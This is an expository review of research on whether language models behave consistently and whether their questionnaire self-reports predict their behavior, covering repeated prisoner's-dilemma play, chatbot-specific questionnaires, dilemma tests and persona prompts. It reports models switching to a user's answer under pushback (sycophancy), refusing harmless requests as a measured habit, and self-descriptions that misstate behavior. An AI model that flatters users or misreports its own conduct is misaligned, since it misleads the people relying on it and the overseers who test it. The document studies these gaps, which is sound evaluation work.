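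The payoff size and language chosen for a screening game can also affect the result. Of the five models that Han, Huynh and colleagues tested, Grok 4.20 could look like the best or the worst teammate, depending on the size of the payoffs in the prompt.

### Successive rounds with a partner

In a game with several rounds, a player can respond to its partner's earlier moves. The best-known rule is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's last move. Over ten rounds, tit-for-tat cooperates 100 percent of the time with a partner that always cooperates, 10 percent with one that always defects, and 60 percent with one that alternates, starting with cooperation. The player follows the same rule in all three cases, so a tester who compared only the cooperation rates would wrongly conclude that it was inconsistent.

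A better approach is to measure how often a model cooperates after each of its partner's possible moves. Affonso did this for all 25 models, four of which appear here.

| Model | After partner cooperates | After partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Claude Opus 4.6 played much like tit-for-tat. If its partners cooperate in a share x of rounds, its own expected rate, leaving aside the first round, is roughly

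4.5 + (92.8 − 4.5) × x percent

This comes to about 75 percent when its partners cooperate 80 percent of the time, and about 22 percent when they cooperate 20 percent of the time. Its published rate of 71.5 percent therefore partly reflects how often its partners cooperated.

This matters when comparing models because they didn't all face the same partners. Claude Opus 4.6 and eight other large models played only against scripted strategies, while the other 16 models also played one another. Two versions of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, both in the second group, cooperated about 40 percent of the time. Opus's rule would produce the same rate with partners that cooperated that often, so some of the gap between the Claude models may come from their partners. GPT-5 Nano's low rate can't be due to its partners, since it defected almost regardless of what they did.

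A model can also consistently follow a rule that depends on the round. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54 percent of the time through round nine but never in round ten, the final round, when its partner could no longer retaliate. If this drop recurs in every game, it is part of the model's consistent behavior.

Scripted partners help distinguish strategies that otherwise look alike. *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023) paired GPT-4 with a partner that defects once and then cooperates. Against it, tit-for-tat defects once in return and then cooperates again, a player that holds grudges keeps defecting, and an unconditional cooperator keeps cooperating. A tester can also change the partner's strategy mid-game. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (Singh, 2025) found that models responded to such changes within a few rounds.

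Consistent behavior can be a sign that a model is ignoring its situation. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people cooperated 56.1 percent of the time with a fixed partner but only 28.5 percent when the researchers shuffled partners, which makes it harder to reward or punish anyone. A Qwen model cooperated in every round of both versions.

In the experiment by Han, Huynh and colleagues, all five models' choices depended more on their own previous moves than on their partners'. Play in most games didn't exactly match tit-for-tat or any of three other textbook rules.

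*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, September 2026) studied whether an agent keeps to one action within a single interaction. Pairs of agents running the same small model played ten rounds of four games, including the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, set in six stories. In half the games, each agent sent its partner a one-sentence, non-binding message before every round. The table gives the share of rounds in which an agent changed its action from the round before, averaged over games and stories.

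| Model | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 94.4% | 11.3% |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 91.7% | 18.2% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 37.0% | 28.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 32.0% | 17.5% |
| Average | 63.8% | 18.9% |

Messages reduced switching significantly in 71 of the 96 combinations of model, game and story. They increased it in five, all in stories about social life or teams. Most of the drop in average switching came from Qwen and Granite, and Qwen went from the most changeable of the four models to the least. The agents mainly settled on cooperation, and the share of rounds in which both partners cooperated rose by 26 to 30 percentage points, depending on the game.

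Without messages, Qwen and Granite changed their action in more than 90 percent of rounds, which means they were alternating. An agent that cooperates with a fixed probability p, regardless of what happened before, changes its action in 2p(1 − p) of rounds on average, which is at most 50 percent.

Mutual tit-for-tat can't explain the alternation either. Two tit-for-tat players that start with the same move never change it, and two that start with different moves swap them every round, so exactly one of them cooperates each round. Most of the alternating pairs moved together, both cooperating in one round and both defecting in the next. They did so even in a game where cooperating always gives a higher payoff.

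A model that follows the rule "do the opposite of your own last move" would produce this pattern. The rule is poor for earning points, but a model that follows it is perfectly consistent, so a high switching rate alone doesn't show that a model lacks a consistent policy. Lorè and colleagues mention this possibility and note that testing it would require changing how the prompt presents earlier rounds.

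The content of the messages explains only part of their effect. In a follow-up, Lorè and colleagues kept the history of each game fixed and changed only the latest message. A real message from the partner reduced Qwen's expected switching by 12.9 points, compared with 7.4 points for unrelated text. For Falcon, unrelated text reduced switching about as much as the real message did (4.8 and 4.4 points). Some of the reduction may therefore come from having more text in the prompt, so tests that add communication to a game should include a condition with irrelevant messages.

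## Testing whether questionnaires rank models as their behavior does

Observing a model in many tasks, roles and games is slow and expensive, while a questionnaire takes minutes. A questionnaire could be used instead if, for example, the models that rate themselves as most cautious also act most cautiously. Testing this requires correlating self-reports with behavior across models.

Fish and colleagues found a link between models' answers to a risk survey and the riskiness of their advice. Zhao and colleagues found almost no link between models' Big Five scores and their behavior as agents, but this may be because Big Five questions don't suit language models. Contreras (2026) tested this explanation in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, using a questionnaire about things chatbots do.

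### A questionnaire written for chatbots

Contreras wrote 300 items on habits such as refusing harmless requests, adding disclaimers and agreeing with users. For 240 of them, models rated a statement such as "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for" from 1 to 5. The other 60 described a user's request and offered four possible replies. Each of 25 models from 17 developers answered every item 30 times at a temperature of 1, each time in a new conversation.

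Factor analysis, which groups items whose scores rise and fall together, reduced 100 of the statements to five factors:

- **Responsiveness:** adapting to the user and engaging with the request
- **Deference:** keeping to what the user asked and withholding judgment
- **Guardedness:** treating ambiguous requests with caution or refusing them
- **Boldness:** giving original, confident and opinionated answers
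- **Verbosity:** adding disclaimers, preambles and offers of further help

The questionnaire was highly reliable by the usual internal checks. Cronbach's alpha was at least 0.93 for every factor, and scores from the first 15 runs correlated at 0.965 or more with scores from the last 15.

To measure behavior, Contreras gave every model 20 ordinary user requests, four for each factor, and collected five replies to each. This gave 2,500 replies, and 151 people rated 300 of them. For each factor, they rated how much they agreed with a statement such as "The AI held back from fully engaging with what was asked". Three LLM judges rated all 2,500 replies on the same statements, except that no judge rated models from its own developer. The table shows how the resulting scores correlated across the 25 models.

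| Factor | Self-report and people | Self-report and LLM judges | People and LLM judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

People and LLM judges agreed fairly well about how the models behaved, so the models did differ in ways that self-report could have predicted. But self-report correlated with the human ratings at only 0.09 on average (95 percent confidence interval −0.07 to 0.18). For example, Llama 4 Maverick's questionnaire answers placed it slightly below the average model in guardedness, while people rated it almost two standard deviations above average. Claude Opus 4.6's answers placed it two standard deviations below average in guardedness, and people rated it slightly above.

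People's self-reports are often linked this weakly to their behavior too, and not only for risk-taking. Liu and colleagues cite correlations of roughly 0 to 0.20 between self-reports and behavioral measures of the same trait.

### Correcting for noisy ratings

Because noise in either measure weakens a correlation, researchers often correct for it:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of self-report × reliability of ratings)

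The denominator is also a ceiling, the correlation a tester would expect if the models described themselves perfectly. To estimate the reliability of the human ratings, Contreras repeatedly split each model's ratings into random halves and correlated the halves across models. For verbosity, reliability was 0.31 for the ratings and 0.994 for self-report, so the ceiling is √(0.994 × 0.31), or about 0.56. The observed correlation of 0.40 is 71 percent of that.

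| Factor | Reliability of human ratings | Ceiling | Observed | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| Deference | 0.31 | 0.55 | −0.10 | −0.18 |
| Guardedness | 0.62 | 0.78 | −0.14 | −0.18 |
| Boldness | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Verbosity | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.71 |

The correction makes little difference to four of the factors. Guardedness is the most informative factor, because people's ratings of it were the most reliable and still didn't match the models' self-reports.

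The corrected figure for verbosity is high but very uncertain. The confidence interval for the observed correlation of 0.40 runs from −0.18 to 0.70, and leaving out one developer can lower the correlation to 0.20. Self-reported verbosity also barely predicted how many words a model wrote (0.12). If self-reported verbosity does predict behavior, it predicts whether replies seem to contain unrequested material rather than how long they are.

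The correction also doesn't account for differences in the requests sampled for each model. People rated only about 12 of each model's 100 replies, and those replies answered different requests for different models. A model could seem guarded because its sample happened to include more requests that call for caution. Both halves of its ratings would mostly come from the same replies, so they would agree and the estimated reliability would stay high.

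Two other results suggest this isn't why the correlations are low. The LLM judges rated every model on all 20 requests, and their ratings were hardly any closer to self-report. Contreras also compared the models separately within each request and found a reliable positive correlation only for verbosity, averaging 0.22.

The result for guardedness is inconclusive because only four of the 20 requests targeted it. On those four, the correlation was +0.35, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.62. A test with many more such requests might find a link.

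### Items that all count the same way

Contreras wrote about half of the statements as reverse-keyed items, but the factor analysis produced at least four factors, out of five, in which every item is scored in the same direction. A model scores high on responsiveness by disagreeing with all 29 of that factor's statements, and high on deference by disagreeing with all 26. It scores high on guardedness or boldness by agreeing with all of that factor's statements.

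Some of these statements contradict each other. One responsiveness item is "I treat user instructions as a starting point rather than a fixed specification", and another describes following instructions exactly as stated. Disagreeing with either one raises a model's responsiveness score. A model that answered "strongly disagree" to every item would get the highest possible score on responsiveness and deference and the lowest on guardedness and boldness.

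The scores therefore can't separate a trait from response bias, which Meyer and colleagues found to be the main difference between models on other questionnaires. The correlations between factors fit this explanation. Disagreeing with items raises the scores for both responsiveness and deference, which correlate at 0.43. Agreeing raises the scores for boldness, which correlates with responsiveness at −0.63, and guardedness, which correlates with deference at −0.64. The other correlations among the five factors are weak.

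Contreras acknowledges that a habit of agreeing may inflate the questionnaire's internal consistency, but still concludes that the gap between questionnaire and behavior is a property of self-report in language models. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that this questionnaire doesn't rank models as their behavior does. An earlier version of the paper reported a positive correlation for guardedness, which disappeared when Contreras corrected the scoring.

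The 60 items with four possible replies covered the same topics as the statements, but the two formats ranked the models in unrelated orders, with an average correlation of −0.07. When the formats rank the models differently on a trait such as caution, they can't both match the models' behavior.

### When LLM judges agree with self-report

For responsiveness, self-report correlated at 0.53 with LLM judges' ratings but only 0.18 with human ratings. A correlation of 0.53 would normally count as good evidence that the questionnaire works, so a tester who relied only on LLM judges would have reached a different conclusion.

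One possible reason is that the judges and the models they rate have learned a similar idea of what a helpful assistant sounds like. A model might draw on that idea both when it describes itself and when it replies, and a judge might then rate the reply highly for fitting it. The judge's rating would match the model's self-report even if users found the reply generic. Adding more judges wouldn't remove a bias they all share, and their agreement would make the ratings look more trustworthy than they are.

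Contreras checked whether the judges' assessments and the questionnaire scores were correlated because both varied with reply length, formatting and the number of exclamation marks. Holding these constant raised the correlation from 0.53 to 0.67, so they don't explain it. General ability might explain it, if more capable models reject more of the statements and also write replies that judges prefer.

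The evidence for a shared bias is suggestive at best. The difference between 0.53 and 0.18 is statistically significant (p = 0.04), but it would not be after correcting for the five such comparisons made. A second test is whether a single quality could underlie all three scores. If it did, the correlation between self-report and people would be at least the product of the other two correlations, 0.53 × 0.59, or about 0.31. The observed 0.18 is lower, but with 25 models the difference could be due to chance.

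The judges' bias is clearer for verbosity. Their ratings correlated with word count at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings, so the judges were mostly rating length.

### Turning statements into dilemmas

The requests that Contreras used shared a theme with the questionnaire, but they didn't test particular statements. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, matched the two much more closely. They began with 260 statements from established questionnaires on empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness, and turned them into situational judgment tests:

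1. **Reword the statement as advice.** A statement about putting yourself in someone's shoes when you are upset with them became one about recommending that people do so. The researchers dropped about 100 statements that made no sense as advice, such as one about sweating when anxious.
2. **Write the dilemmas.** A language model wrote 16 short requests for advice for each remaining statement. Each offered one action that fits the statement and one that goes against it. In one dilemma, a sale on a trip to Iceland ends in five minutes, and the user hasn't yet checked their savings or work schedule.
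3. **Check the match.** Three people had to agree that the dilemma was genuine and that the two actions really tested the statement. They rejected 8 percent of the dilemmas. When the researchers deliberately paired 100 dilemmas with the wrong statements, the rejection rate rose to 87 percent, so the raters were paying attention.
4. **Collect the choices.** Ten people said which action they preferred. Each of 25 models answered 20 times in its own words, with an instruction to recommend exactly one action, and an LLM judge identified which one it had recommended.

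The final set contained about 2,300 dilemmas. Even where people were evenly split, the models mostly gave the same recommendation in more than 90 percent of their runs. They also tended to agree with each other. When Taubenfeld and colleagues took one answer from each of ten models, on average at least 83 percent of the models chose the same action, however divided people were. This leaves fairly small differences between models for a questionnaire to predict.

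The models reported their tendencies by rating their agreement with the statements from 1 to 7. Taubenfeld and colleagues compared these ratings with the models' choices in dilemmas where fewer than 70 percent of people agreed on what to do, because a model might pick an obviously correct action whatever its tendency. All 25 models rated themselves below 4 on impulsiveness, yet most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time.

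This may not be a contradiction, because a rating and a choice rate are on different scales. How often a model chooses the impulsive action depends on how tempting the dilemma makes it, and a rating of 3 out of 7 doesn't imply any particular rate. Taubenfeld and colleagues also selected dilemmas that divided people, so people chose the impulsive action fairly often too. Someone who is only a little impulsive in daily life could reasonably do the same.

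The order of the models is stronger evidence because it doesn't require the scales to match. If self-report worked, the models that rated themselves as more impulsive should have recommended the impulsive action more often, whatever the overall rate. Taubenfeld and colleagues found that self-report often failed to predict this order for any of the four traits, and that the relationship was even weaker when they included all the dilemmas, but the first version of the paper, from February 2026, shows this only in scatter plots, without correlation coefficients. In a later summary with the same title, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and Nezry (2026) write more cautiously of "potential limitations" in self-report.

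### Gaps measured in points

Liu and colleagues found an average gap of 22.7 percentage points between questionnaire scores and choices, but this figure has the same problem. They converted both measures to a scale from 0 to 100, so the middle questionnaire answer and choosing an option half the time both become 50. Giving two measures the same range doesn't make their values equivalent. If three models score 20, 30 and 40 on a questionnaire and 50, 60 and 70 in their choices, the gap is 30 points for each, even though the questionnaire ranks them in the same order as their choices do.

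The careful option was always B, which could also have produced a gap of about this size by itself. Seven of the models chose B 79 percent of the time on average. A model that chose B at that rate regardless of the scenario and gave the middle answer to every questionnaire item would have a gap of 29 points on all 20 behaviors.

The largest gap in the study, 47.5 points, was for acting rashly when upset. Here the models described themselves as more impulsive than their choices suggested, the opposite of what Taubenfeld and colleagues found. Both results could be correct, since the two studies used different models, statements and scenarios. But the direction of a gap depends on how the researchers build the test, so neither result is enough to conclude that models in general understate or overstate their impulsiveness.

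*Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025) compares the values models state with the actions they choose. Seven models rated how much they agreed with 56 values, such as loyalty and social power, in 132 combinations of a country and a topic. They then chose between an action expressing the value and one opposing it, drawn from a set of 14,784 actions. On the main measure of how well the models' choices matched their stated values, an F1 score with a maximum of 1, GPT-4o-mini scored highest at 0.56 and GPT-3.5-turbo lowest at 0.18.

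The models' statements and choices conflicted in only 14 to 19 percent of cases. The F1 scores make contradictions look more frequent because they ignore cases in which a model endorsed a value both times, which were the majority. The published figures imply that GPT-3.5-turbo rejected a value in words about 1,540 times and chose the opposing action in only about 155 of those cases. GPT-4o-mini chose the opposing action in about half of the cases where it had rejected a value. GPT-3.5-turbo's score is therefore low mostly because it almost always chose the action that expressed the value, whatever it had said before.

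The "actions" in this study are also close to self-report, since each is a first-person sentence about what the speaker does, and the model only has to pick one. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, 2026) instead scored the values expressed in free-text advice. When four models answered without reasoning first, their advice scored between 0.44 and 0.48 for agreement with their stated values, compared with about 0.30 for random labels. Some of the shortfall probably comes from the scoring, which treats a value the reply doesn't mention as neutral. A model may endorse several values for a dilemma and then write a short reply that promotes only one or two.

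Both studies measure how well each model's statements match its own choices, but not whether models that endorse loyalty more strongly than others also act more loyally.

### Why a risk survey might do better

In the study by Fish and colleagues, risk survey scores correlated with the riskiness of advice at 0.39, close to the 0.40 correlation between self-reported verbosity and human ratings. Guardedness, at −0.14, is the furthest of the five factors from the survey result, but even that difference falls just short of statistical significance (p ≈ 0.06). Still, the five factors' average correlation of 0.09 suggests that most of them are less predictive than the risk survey.

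Researchers have tested noise in the behavior scores more directly than any other explanation for the weak agreement between self-report and behavior, and noise alone doesn't explain it. Contreras corrected for unreliable ratings and also compared self-report with measures that need no rater, such as word counts, and most of the correlations stayed low. Taubenfeld and colleagues scored far more behavior, 20 answers to each of about 2,300 dilemmas, and self-report still ranked the models poorly.

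The method of scoring may matter too. Fish and colleagues had a judge compare two replies to the same dilemma, which is often easier than scoring each reply on a fixed scale. Two results are indirect evidence against this explanation. The risk survey still predicted advice when the measure was a simple count of how often each model recommended the riskier option. And comparing models within each request didn't produce a link for four of the factors that Contreras studied. But those comparisons still used ratings on a fixed scale, so a full test would have to apply both scoring methods to the same replies.

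The risk survey also covers a narrower subject than some of the other questionnaires. The responsiveness factor, for example, draws on 11 of the 12 topics that Contreras started with, so it is hard to say what behavior it should predict. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) found that a fine-grained questionnaire predicted behavior far better than the Big Five, but that was a within-model test. A narrow subject doesn't seem to be enough, because Taubenfeld and colleagues matched their dilemmas to individual statements and self-report still failed. The risk survey helped to predict behavior in career and family dilemmas, even though its questions about skydiving and affairs were a much looser match.

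The choice of models could also explain part of the difference. Fish and colleagues removed 25 of their 54 models for incompetence or inconsistency. Contreras tested 25 models and kept them all, and Taubenfeld and colleagues included very small models, one with only 0.6 billion parameters. A model that can't follow a dilemma adds noise to any ranking. The studies also differ in their questionnaires and tasks, so comparing them can't show how much the choice of models matters. Screening all three sets of models with the same test would help isolate its effect.

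These explanations are hard to separate with so few models. Contreras estimates that reliably detecting a true correlation of 0.40 would take about 50 models. With 25, the chance of a statistically significant result is only about one in two, so two studies of equally good questionnaires could easily reach opposite conclusions.

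## Testing whether one model's answers track its own behavior

A questionnaire that can't rank models may still be useful for tracking changes in one model. Suppose a company rewrites its chatbot's system prompt, the standing instructions that come before every conversation, and the chatbot then rates itself as more cautious. To find out whether it also acts more cautiously, the company needs a within-model correlation, which compares one model's self-reports with its behavior across settings and ignores differences between models.

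The two kinds of correlation can have opposite signs. In this invented example, three models rate their own caution from 1 to 7 and then choose between safe and risky options, under two system prompts.

| Model | Rating, prompt 1 | Safe choices, prompt 1 | Rating, prompt 2 | Safe choices, prompt 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 30% | 3 | 20% |
| B | 4 | 50% | 5 | 40% |
| C | 6 | 70% | 7 | 60% |

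The questionnaire ranks the models perfectly, because their average ratings (2.5, 4.5 and 6.5) rise with their average rates of safe choices (25, 45 and 65 percent). But within every model, the prompt that raises the rating lowers the rate of safe choices. A questionnaire can also track changes in each model's behavior but rank the models no better than chance.

A near-zero correlation across 25 models, such as Contreras found, doesn't conflict with a clear correlation within models, though researchers often cite the two kinds of study against each other. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) measured both relationships in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* and got different results from the same data. Among their 11 models, those with higher average neuroticism scores took fewer risks in a card game (a standardized coefficient of 0.63). But when a single model's neuroticism score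 changed from one setting to another, its risk-taking hardly changed with it (−0.05).

They suggest that self-reports could therefore help people choose between models, but the evidence is thin. Of eight pairings of a Big Five trait with a task, only this one had a significant between-model link in the expected direction, and another had a significant link in the opposite direction.

### Personality scores in 27 settings

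An earlier study by an overlapping team, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave 12 instruction-tuned models a Big Five questionnaire and another on self-regulation. The models also did four tasks adapted from psychology:

- **Cards.** The model decides how many of 32 face-down cards to turn over. Good cards earn points, while a bad card loses points and ends the game, so turning over more cards is riskier.
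- **Bias.** The model assigns words such as "joy" and "hatred" to one of two social groups, and the score shows how closely it follows stereotypes.
- **Honesty.** The model answers a factual question and rates its confidence from 0 to 10, then sees its answer and rates its confidence again. One score compares confidence with accuracy, and another compares the two ratings.
- **Conformity.** The model answers yes or no to a moral dilemma, then sees it again with a user arguing for the opposite answer. The score is how often the model switches, which is one of the several behaviors that researchers call sycophancy.

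Han and colleagues ran each model 27 times, three times for each combination of three system prompts and three temperatures. They then tested whether a model's trait scores predicted its task scores. About 24 percent of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52 percent were in the direction that studies of people would predict, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

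The published percentages imply that 84 of 350 links between the models' answers and behavior (24 percent) were significant, 44 of them in the expected direction. At the usual 5 percent threshold, chance alone would produce about 18 significant links. Perhaps the models' answers and behavior really were related, but not in the way they are in people. A model that always conformed less as its agreeableness score rose would be quite predictable, yet this analysis would count it as a failure. Alternatively, the tests may have overstated the significance. Repeated runs at a low temperature can be nearly identical, and treating them as independent makes weak links look significant.

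Qwen3-235B was the only model whose links ran in the expected direction reliably more often than chance (82 percent).

### How much there was to predict

Measuring a correlation within one model requires its answers and behavior to vary between runs. The three system prompts in this study were an empty one, "You are a helpful assistant" and "Respond to instructions". None of them gives a model a reason to be more agreeable or less anxious, and neither does a new random seed (the number that fixes the chance element in a run). The test therefore mostly checks whether a model's behavior follows small, chance differences in its trait scores.

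Kocielnik and colleagues later checked this with the same kind of settings, giving each model the Big Five questionnaire twice under the same temperature, seed and system prompt. Within models, the two sets of scores correlated at only 0.01 for openness, 0.02 for extraversion, 0.03 for conscientiousness, 0.07 for agreeableness and 0.10 for neuroticism, so nearly all the variation between settings was noise.

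Noise in two measures limits how strongly they can correlate. When the questionnaire and the task come in separate conversations, neuroticism could correlate with behavior at no more than about √0.10 = 0.32, even if the behavior scores were perfectly reliable. For openness, the ceiling is 0.10. A near-zero correlation in such a design doesn't show that a model's personality is unrelated to its behavior, because the design hardly varied the personality.

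Kocielnik and colleagues nevertheless argue that measurement noise doesn't explain why the Big Five failed. They point to Cronbach's alpha, which reached human levels when the models played characters. But alpha only measures how well the items agree within one sitting. The models received all 44 items together, so their early answers could influence the later ones. That could make the items agree in every sitting even if the total score changed from one sitting to the next.

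### Giving the model a trait

Persona prompts create larger differences. Han and colleagues told some models to be "agreeable, supportive, compassionate", or similar, and gave others the ordinary system prompts. They then tested how well a model's scores predicted whether it had been given the persona. For self-reported agreeableness, the coefficient β was 3.95, so an increase of one standard deviation multiplied the odds that the persona was present by e^3.95, or about 52. For sycophancy, β was 0.03, which multiplies the odds by 1.03.

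The effect on sycophancy varied across the persona's three wordings, with β ranging from −0.05 to 0.32 and highly significant at the top of that range. The plain-language summary of *The Personality Illusion* on the website of ICML, a machine-learning conference, describes a "much weaker effect" on behavior, which fits these numbers better than no effect.

The comparison also favors the questionnaire, because a model just told that it is agreeable and compassionate can agree that it is kind and considerate mostly by recognizing synonyms. It is much less clear how a compassionate character should respond when a user disagrees about a moral dilemma, since compassion may be the reason for its first answer. A second persona, built from words such as "disciplined", "organized" and "focused", was meant to raise self-regulation. It raised conscientiousness even more, probably because those words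 resemble the conscientiousness items, but it had no significant effect on risk-taking in the card game.

Persona prompts can change behavior when the task offers an obvious way to act on the trait. In the negotiations run by Han, Kwon and Gratch, agreeable buyers gave up far more of their refund than disagreeable ones. So the null result for sycophancy may be due as much to the choice of task as to the persona prompts.

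### Asking about one specific act

Broad traits predict single acts poorly in people too. To predict a particular act, psychologists often use the Theory of Planned Behavior, which Icek Ajzen set out in 1991. In this theory, the best predictor of what people will do is what they intend to do, which depends on their attitude to the act, the social pressure they feel (the "subjective norm") and how much control they think they have. Questionnaires based on the theory specify the act, the setting and the time. People's intentions, measured this way, correlate with their behavior at about 0.47.

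Kocielnik and colleagues wrote such questions for the four tasks. In one item, for example, the model rates from 1 to 7 how firmly it intends to stick to a loss-averse strategy through 20 rounds of the card game. Each task had two strategies, and the model answered about one of them at a time:

| Task | First strategy | Second strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Cards | Avoid losses | Seek gains |
| Conformity | Judge independently | Defer when uncertain |
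| Honesty | Match confidence to accuracy | Keep confidence stable |
| Bias | Sort words without bias | Sort fast and by intuition |

The 27 settings and two strategies gave about 54 observations per model and task. The behavior score measured how well the model's behavior matched the strategy in the questionnaire. The prompts did not tell the model to act as it had said it would.

When the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation, answers and behavior correlated at 0.25 on average, or 0.40 without the bias task. The Big Five traits with the highest correlations reached only 0.06 or 0.07 on the same three tasks. Of 88 combinations of model, trait and task, three showed a significant correlation, slightly fewer than expected by chance.

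### One comparison counted 54 times

The contrast between 0.40 and 0.06 is less fair than it looks, because of how the calculation treats the two strategies. Suppose a model turns over 8 of the 32 cards in every run. On a scale from 0 to 1, its play might match the loss-averse strategy at 0.75 and the gain-seeking one at 0.25. If it always rates its intention to follow the loss-averse strategy at 6 and the gain-seeking one at 3, the correlation is +1. If it swaps the ratings, the correlation is −1. The model's behavior is the same in both cases, and the 54 observations show only whether it gave the higher rating to the strategy that is closer to what it does.

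The published scatter plots show this pattern in the honesty, conformity and bias tasks. In each, the points form two clusters, one per strategy, as Kocielnik and colleagues point out. The card game was the only task in which behavior also changed gradually with the ratings within each strategy. The Big Five items mention no strategy, so they could not have produced a correlation this way.

A stricter analysis compared the difference between a model's ratings of the two strategies with the difference in its behavior, across 297 matched pairs. The correlation rose from 0.22 to 0.46 for the card game and fell from 0.47 to −0.02 for conformity. The method doesn't suit the honesty task, because a model could follow both strategies at once: it could match its confidence to its accuracy and also keep that confidence stable. The card game therefore has the best evidence of a graded link between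 intentions and behavior, even though its original correlation was the weakest of the three.

The same point helps to explain the bias task, where the correlation was −0.59. One explanation is that models give high ratings to sorting words without bias but then sort them by stereotype anyway, so their behavior matches the strategy they rated lower and the correlation is negative. This is simpler than the explanation from Kocielnik and colleagues, who compare the result to people who try hard to suppress a prejudice and end up showing more of it. If they were right, the models that most strongly intend to be unbiased would be the most biased. But the between-model coefficient was −0.03, so models with stronger intentions were no more biased than the rest.

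### A lasting tendency or a nudge

A model's answers and behavior can be linked for two reasons. The model may have a lasting tendency that shapes both, for example one that makes it endorse caution and turn over few cards. Or the questionnaire may influence the behavior, because the questions and answers are still in the conversation when the task begins and the model acts consistently with them.

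Putting the questionnaire and the task in separate conversations removes the second route, because the text of the answers can no longer influence the task. A lasting tendency would still affect both. Kocielnik and colleagues ran both versions with the same temperature, seed and system prompt. The last column of the table shows whether a model's behavior in a given setting was similar in the two versions.

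| Task | Answers and behavior, same conversation | Answers and behavior, separate conversations | Behavior in one version and the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Cards | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Conformity | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

For conformity, the link disappeared because asking a model about independence nearly eliminated the behavior being measured. The models switched to the user's answer 55 percent of the time with no questionnaire beforehand, 43 percent after a questionnaire about deferring when uncertain, and almost 0 percent after one about judging independently. A safety test that asked about independence first would have found very little sycophancy in models that otherwise gave in more than half the time.

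The Big Five questionnaire had a similar effect, though it doesn't mention conformity. After answering it, the models switched 17 percent of the time and turned over an average of 13.2 cards, compared with 8.9 cards when they hadn't answered any questionnaire. So answering a questionnaire can change a model's behavior even if the answers don't predict that behavior.

These results don't show whether the questions or the model's own answers steered it. A tester could check by inserting false answers into the model's history, as Sandhan and colleagues did with personality items. If the inserted answers reject independence and the model still refuses to switch, the wording of the questions matters more than the answers.

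### What survived the separation

In separate conversations, the honesty link held up on average, but a few models accounted for most of it. The correlation was 0.97 for Llama 3.3 70B, 0.95 for Qwen3-235B and 0.86 for Claude Haiku 4.5, compared with 0.15 or less for seven of the other eight models. Most of those seven had shown a clear link when the questionnaire was in view.

Pooling all four tasks gives a similar result. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 (0.75 in one conversation and 0.65 in separate ones) and Llama 3.3 70B (0.38 and 0.66) had a clearly positive correlation in both settings. Qwen3-235B fell from 0.72 to −0.14.

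Even if a model's answers correlate with its behavior when the two are measured in separate conversations, this doesn't prove that the model has a lasting tendency of its own. The two conversations shared a system prompt, which could have influenced both measures. And if nearly all models say they favor one strategy and also tend to follow it, each will show a positive correlation even if its answers contain nothing specific to it. Behavior was most clearly consistent in the bias task, with a correlation of 0.98 between the two versions, but the models' answers about that behavior were reliably wrong.

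### Models that ran backward

In the same conversation, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an average correlation of −0.53. This is partly due to the bias task (−0.95), where most models had negative correlations. Without that task, its average is about −0.37, still the lowest of the 11 models. Its correlation was −0.73 for honesty and −0.40 between intention and behavior in the conformity task. Claude Haiku 4.5, from the same developer, had correlations of 0.97 and 0.95 on the same two measures.

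Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correlation of −0.73 may mean only that the model gave a somewhat higher rating to the strategy it followed less closely, since each task has two clusters of points. A small change in either rating could make the correlation strongly positive, so the result doesn't establish that the model does the opposite of what it says. The narrow confidence intervals don't reflect this sensitivity, because they treat the 54 observations as independent.

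The backward pattern also did not recur for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose average in separate conversations was 0.10, with an interval that just touches zero. Four other models instead had intervals entirely below zero: DeepSeek V3.1 (−0.29), Qwen 2.5 72B (−0.25), GPT-4o mini (−0.18) and Qwen3-235B (−0.14). The bias task pulls these averages down too. A tester could predict a reliably backward model's behavior by reversing its answers, but the sign would have to stay the same from one conversation to the next, and for Claude 3.7 Sonnet it didn't.

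### Thirty characters

Changing the temperature and seed alters a model very little, so Kocielnik and colleagues repeated the experiment with prompts that gave the models 30 personas, such as a former Olympic discus thrower and a bus driver who dislikes gossipy politicians. The models' answers became more repeatable. Openness scores from two conversations with the same character correlated at 0.61, up from 0.01, and ratings of intention at 0.67, up from 0.53.

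The link between self-description and behavior didn't improve to match. In separate conversations, the correlation for conformity rose from −0.07 to 0.09, the one for honesty fell from 0.53 to 0.38, and the other two barely changed. No model without a positive link gained one. A company that gives its chatbot a character may therefore get a distinctive and steady self-description without a matching change in its behavior.

 

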